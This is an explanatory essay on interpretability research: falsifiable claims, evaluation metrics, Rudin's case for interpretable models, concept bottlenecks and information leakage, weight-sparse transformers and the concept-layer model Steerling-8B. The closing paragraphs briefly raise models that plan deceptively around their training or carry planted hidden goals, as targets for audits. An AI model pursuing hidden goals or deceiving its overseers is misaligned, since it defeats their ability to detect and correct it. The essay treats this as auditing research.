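In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that interpretability could become part of how developers evaluate models if its claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They connect each requirement to a use. To repair a fault, developers need a claim about its cause that an experiment could disprove. They need interpretations that still hold on new data to find faulty reasoning behind correct answers, and to anticipate failures, they need to predict which inputs will cause them.

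Lee and colleagues illustrate the second requirement with a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish as a man. Suppose that in a collection of text every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, and that researchers find a neuron that makes the translation masculine. The neuron might respond to doctors, which would suggest bias, or to men, which would not. Researchers can't tell which from that collection, so they have to look at men who aren't doctors and doctors who aren't men. This is the BERT illusion again, and here it affects whether researchers conclude that the model is biased. Lee and colleagues also cite a case in which researchers used chat conversations to find a feature for refusing requests, but the feature did not carry over to text from the web.

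Critics question current causal claims because changing an SAE feature often affects several behaviours at once, has different effects on similar inputs, or works no better than changing some other feature. If a claim about a feature doesn't say which behaviour should change and by how much, almost any result will seem to fit it.

The demand for falsifiable claims predates Lee and colleagues. They credit Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos, who criticised interpretability research in 2020 for building intuitions instead of testing hypotheses. Olah and colleagues asked for falsifiable claims about circuits in the same year. An earlier example of prediction came in 2018, when Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used a model's visible weights to work out which apartments it would overprice. Lee and colleagues add a reason for developers to care about these tests: a claim that fails one is useless for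 a particular job.

Barez and colleagues turn similar demands into measurements. Their framework asks five things of an interpretation:

- attribution faithfulness, or whether the importance it assigns to each component matches the effect of changing that component
- completeness, or how much of the behaviour it accounts for
- stability, or whether it survives a new random start, different settings or a paraphrased prompt
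- causal validity, or whether the components it identifies are necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour
- human interpretability, or whether it helps people predict, understand or repair the model

The old controls return as part of causal validity. To measure whether some components are necessary, researchers disable them and calculate

necessity = 1 − (performance without the components) / (normal performance)

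If a model normally gets 80% of rhymes right and gets 20% right with ten neurons disabled, the necessity score is 0.75. But if disabling ten random neurons lowers performance to 30%, for a score of 0.63, the first score is only weak evidence that the original ten are especially important for rhyming. The framework therefore requires a comparison with the same number of random components, for much the same reason that Hewitt and Liang required random labels.

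Forward simulation returns as well, this time with people:

explanation utility = P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it)

This is essentially what Hase and Bansal measured in 2020.

Barez and colleagues admit that applying all five measures may take too many resources for large studies, that experiments with people will be a bottleneck, and that the thresholds for success may be arbitrary. Like AuditBench, the framework doesn't measure how often an explanation persuades someone that a sound model is faulty. Its measures for human readers are explanation utility, how consistently people interpret an explanation, and how much more often they fix errors with its help.

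## What became of models designed to be understood?

Researchers need all these checks because an explanation is separate from the model it describes. An inherently interpretable model, built so that a person can directly follow how it works, would make many of the checks unnecessary. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists building such models as the first of three threads in the field, followed by explaining single decisions and studying how networks generalise. Caruana's readable pneumonia model belongs to the first thread.

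### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

The best-known argument for these models came from Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) objected to explaining a model by fitting a second, simpler model to imitate it. She reasoned that such an explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it always matched the original, people could use it instead. If it matches in 90% of cases, a defendant can't tell whether hers is among the other 10%.

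Even an imitation that always gives the same answers as the original model may calculate them differently. The news organisation ProPublica had accused COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, of racial bias. Its journalists had fitted a formula to the COMPAS scores, and the formula used race. Rudin replied that COMPAS might depend on race only through age and criminal history, which are correlated with it. In that case, the formula could reproduce the scores fairly well without showing how COMPAS produced them.

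Her argument is strong against explanations that only imitate a model, but it doesn't rule out every explanation. An account of one part of a network, such as the curve detectors in InceptionV1, can be true even if it is incomplete.

Rudin also attacked the belief that interpretable models are less accurate. DARPA's 2016 call for proposals had illustrated this trade-off with a chart that had no data behind it. Against it she set a model that an algorithm called CORELS had learned from records in Broward County, Florida. It predicts that a person will be arrested within two years if any of these is true:

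- He is a man aged 18 to 20.
- The person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences.
- The person has more than three prior offences.

COMPAS uses more than 130 pieces of information and was about equally accurate. With that many entries, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one mistake if clerks mistype 1% of the entries.

CORELS finds such rules by minimising

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

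With λ at 0.01, a rule is worth adding only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Finding the best list is computationally hard in general, but CORELS solved it for the Florida data in under a minute.

The tie with COMPAS is weaker evidence than it looks, because experts designed COMPAS by hand and it may not be a strong competitor. Rudin had better evidence. Other studies had found that standard machine learning was no better than interpretable methods at predicting reoffending. In 2018, FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin and her colleagues entered an additive model instead, which was as accurate as the black boxes and won a prize. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Her team gained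 much more by using the results to find and correct faults in the data.

She suggested why simple models so often do well. Many different models may fit a limited dataset about equally well, and a large enough collection of good models probably includes a simple one. This reasoning is most convincing when the outcome is hard to predict, as arrests are, because no model can then be much more accurate than the others.

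Rudin proposed a law forbidding black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A milder rule would make companies report how accurate the interpretable alternatives were. She expected resistance, since a company can't easily charge for each use of a model that is just three rules and fits on a card.

### Pixels and words

Rudin limited her strongest claim to data whose inputs already mean something, such as age or number of arrests. A single pixel means almost nothing, and she accepted that deep learning had brought large gains in computer vision. For images, her group built networks that compare parts of a new photograph with parts of their training photographs. One might identify a clay-coloured sparrow by adding up how closely the head, throat and feathers resemble stored examples. The networks calculate their classifications from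 these comparisons, and were about as accurate as the networks they were adapted from. But they learn their own measure of similarity, so a person may not know whether two heads match in colour, shape or something else.

Interpretable models are even harder to design for language. Sharkey and colleagues argue that people have to reverse-engineer networks because networks often solve problems differently than people do. They note that a model 1% of the size of GPT-3 is better than people at predicting the next word of a text. Nobody can write down the rules for a task that no person does as well as the model, so it isn't clear what an interpretable language model would look like.

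### Named concepts in the middle

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, proposed a compromise. They let a neural network process the image but forced its conclusions through a layer of concepts that people had named:

ŷ = f(g(x))

The network g turns an image x into a score for each concept, and f predicts the answer from those scores alone. For knee X-rays, the concepts included bone spurs and a narrowed joint, and the answer was the severity of arthritis. The researchers trained the two parts in three ways. In the independent version, f learned from the true concept labels. In the sequential version, g learned first and f then learned from its predictions. The joint version trained both together to minimise

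error on the answer + λ × error on the concepts

They tried this on 36,369 X-rays with 10 concepts and on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with 112 concepts, such as wing colour.

| Model | Typical X-ray error, on a scale from 0 to 3 | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

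The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on X-rays, but it reduced accuracy on birds by at least 2.4 percentage points. When the researchers gave each species a new kind of background, the jointly trained bottleneck model misidentified 48% of the birds, compared with 63% for the ordinary network.

The main attraction was that a person could correct the model. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, she can change that score and the model will recalculate the severity. When Koh and colleagues replaced two concept scores with their true values, the typical X-ray error fell from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. These corrections came from the dataset's labels, so the experiment doesn't show how well radiologists would correct the model in practice. The method also requires someone to label every concept in the training data.

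Replacing the model's concept scores with the true values could also make its predictions slightly worse, as happened on the X-rays when joint training gave the concepts very little weight. The scores evidently represented something other than the concepts they were named after.

### Information that leaks through

The following year, *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) showed how serious this problem was. Finale Doshi-Velez, who worked on the paper, had earlier written with Been Kim, who helped develop concept bottlenecks.

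Researchers trained a model to tell odd from even handwritten digits through two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", after removing every 4 and 5 from the data. Both concepts were therefore false for every image, so a model that used only their true values would be right half the time, but this model was right 69% of the time.

The extra information was in the exact scores. Suppose the network gives a typical 9 a 3% chance of being a 4, because the shapes are similar, and a typical 0 a 0.1% chance. Both scores mean "not a 4", but the second stage can use the difference to tell 9s from 0s. Similarly, the score a doctor reads for "bone spur" may also carry information about the patient's age or the X-ray machine. If she corrects the score, she changes that information too.

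Leakage occurred in this experiment even though g and f had been trained separately. Adding spare, unnamed concepts to hold whatever the named ones left out did not prevent it either, nor did removing correlations between the concepts. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a stricter design that rounds each concept to yes or no before the second stage. But Mahinpei and colleagues had found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts could carry more information about simple images than expected.

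*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) replied that some leakage is useful, because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. If the list for an animal classifier omits scales, a model restricted to that list will struggle to recognise reptiles. The paper proposed training models to stay accurate when a person supplies the true value of every concept, so that corrections work even though other information gets through. This suits a radiologist who wants accurate predictions and the power to correct them. It helps an auditor less, because a goal that nobody thought to name would be in the information outside the named concepts.

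### Networks made mostly of zeros

In November 2025, researchers at OpenAI tried to make language models understandable without choosing any concepts in advance. Leo Gao, who defended complete reverse-engineering a few weeks later, led the work. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, reasoned that networks are hard to follow because each neuron connects to so many others. They trained small models on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero:

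1. Start with an ordinary network and make a normal training update.
2. In each table of weights, keep the largest and set the rest to zero.
3. Repeat, keeping fewer weights as training continues, until the network reaches its target. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was not zero.

They then chose 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a piece of text should end with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network that could still do it when they fixed everything else at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

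The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One early neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where that value determines whether the closing mark is double or single.

Another circuit led to a testable prediction. The model determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues realised that a very long list would dilute the average, so the model should close a long nested list with too few brackets. It did, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This successful prediction is much better evidence that researchers understand the model than a small circuit alone.

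Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run. Modern chips are fast because they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and zeros scattered through a block save almost no work. The researchers thought even specially designed hardware could not close the gap. They also had trouble keeping the circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights.

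When Gao and colleagues enlarged a network but kept the number of nonzero weights the same, it became more capable and easier to interpret. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) later reported that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in these models could be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. Both results come from small networks, however, and even there the circuit for counting brackets was so entangled with the rest of the network that Gao and colleagues doubted anyone could trace it without knowing the task.

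### Steerling-8B

The largest attempt so far returned to named concepts. In February 2026, the company Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion weights. Guide Labs promised in its announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), that users could trace any word the model generated to the input, to concepts a person can understand and to the training data. In August, *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) called Steerling-8B the largest publicly available language model that was interpretable by design.

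Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how Guide Labs built it. Julius Adebayo, who had scrambled networks to test saliency maps in 2018, is one of the authors. No list of concepts existed for text on this scale, so they had software tag millions of documents, merged the tags into more than 33,000 concepts and labelled over a trillion tokens with them. They put a concept layer just before the model's output, where the score for each possible next token is an exact sum:

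score = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

A user can therefore see how much each named concept added, and can turn a concept up or down without retraining.

Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without the concept layer over a thousandfold range of computing power. The layer made predictions slightly worse, but the effect did not grow with scale, and larger models relied more on the concepts and less on the remainder. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. This is the best evidence yet that a language model can have an interpretable part and remain competitive.

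But only the concept layer, which has 4% of the model's weights, is interpretable. The rest form a fairly ordinary network that determines which concepts to activate. If the model refuses a request because a concept such as "illegal activity" is active, the sum shows how much the concept contributed but not why the network activated it. Leakage is also a concern. In the forum post *Steerling-8B*, a critic warned that training concepts to match labels could make a model look interpretable without the concepts causing its decisions. The exact sum partly answers this, since every concept does affect the score, but a concept still might not mean what its label suggests.

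The controls performed poorly in an outside test. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave Steerling-8B descriptions of patients, some of whom needed urgent care. They looked for concepts associated with each kind of emergency, then changed those concepts to see whether the model would catch the cases it had missed. They also tried a steering vector on Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary model.

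| Change | Missed emergencies corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B, relevant concepts turned off | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling-8B, random concepts turned off | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, strong steering vector | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Oddly, turning the relevant concepts off worked better than turning them on, but no better than changing concepts at random. The edits seem mostly to have disrupted the answers. The test covered only one medical task, and the models' original answers involved random sampling, so a few might have changed without the edits. Basu and colleagues also describe the concepts as medical, whereas Guide Labs drew them from web pages, code, mathematics and academic writing, so the model may have lacked suitable ones. Still, the main promise of concept bottlenecks in 2020 was that correcting a concept would improve the answer,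 and in this test the ordinary model was easier to correct.

### Cheap enough for what?

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, DeepMind's interpretability team acknowledged some progress on inherently interpretable models but saw no signs that the techniques would become efficient enough for frontier models, the most capable ones available. This still looks right for sparse weights, and OpenAI's researchers had said much the same about their own method. Steerling-8B, released in February 2026, is a partial counterexample because its concept layer adds little computation. So far, researchers can understand a model thoroughly only if it is small and inefficient, and the methods efficient enough for larger models give only a limited view of how they work.

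A model can be useful even if it is less capable than frontier models. Gao and colleagues suggested building a series of sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, a leading language model of 2020, and looking for the same circuits in stronger models. The bracket mistake that sparse and ordinary models share slightly supports this plan. Researchers could also use sparse models to test other methods, for example by checking whether a sparse autoencoder finds a circuit they already understand. These models would probably reveal less about deception, because a model at GPT-3's level may know too little about its own training to plan around it.

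The other option is to make only part of a large model sparse. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with bridges that translate each model's activations into the other's. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to produce the other mark. A second experiment had a weaker effect. Gao and colleagues proposed using the method on narrow but important behaviour, such as deception or refusal.

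Rudin's objection applies here, because a sparse model trained to match another model is also an imitation. It could match the original on every example researchers try and still differ on an important one they didn't try. The objection would no longer apply if developers ran the sparse part in place of the original part, because they would then be using the part they understood. Only that part would need extra computation.

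Companies might consider sparse models for jobs where mistakes are very expensive if someone could train one with billions of nonzero weights and readable circuits, using perhaps ten times the usual computing power instead of hundreds of times.

For concept models, whether the concepts can be trusted matters more than the drawbacks of building them in. Researchers outside Guide Labs would have to show that changing a named concept corrects the errors it should, far more often than an equally large change to a random concept does. A harder test would be to plant the same hidden goal in Steerling-8B and in an ordinary model of similar ability, then compare how often auditors identify it in each. If the goal appeared among the named concepts, designing models to be understood would have helped with detecting hidden goals, the problem that safety researchers care about most. If it ended up in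 the unnamed part of the model, auditors would still need probes and sparse autoencoders.
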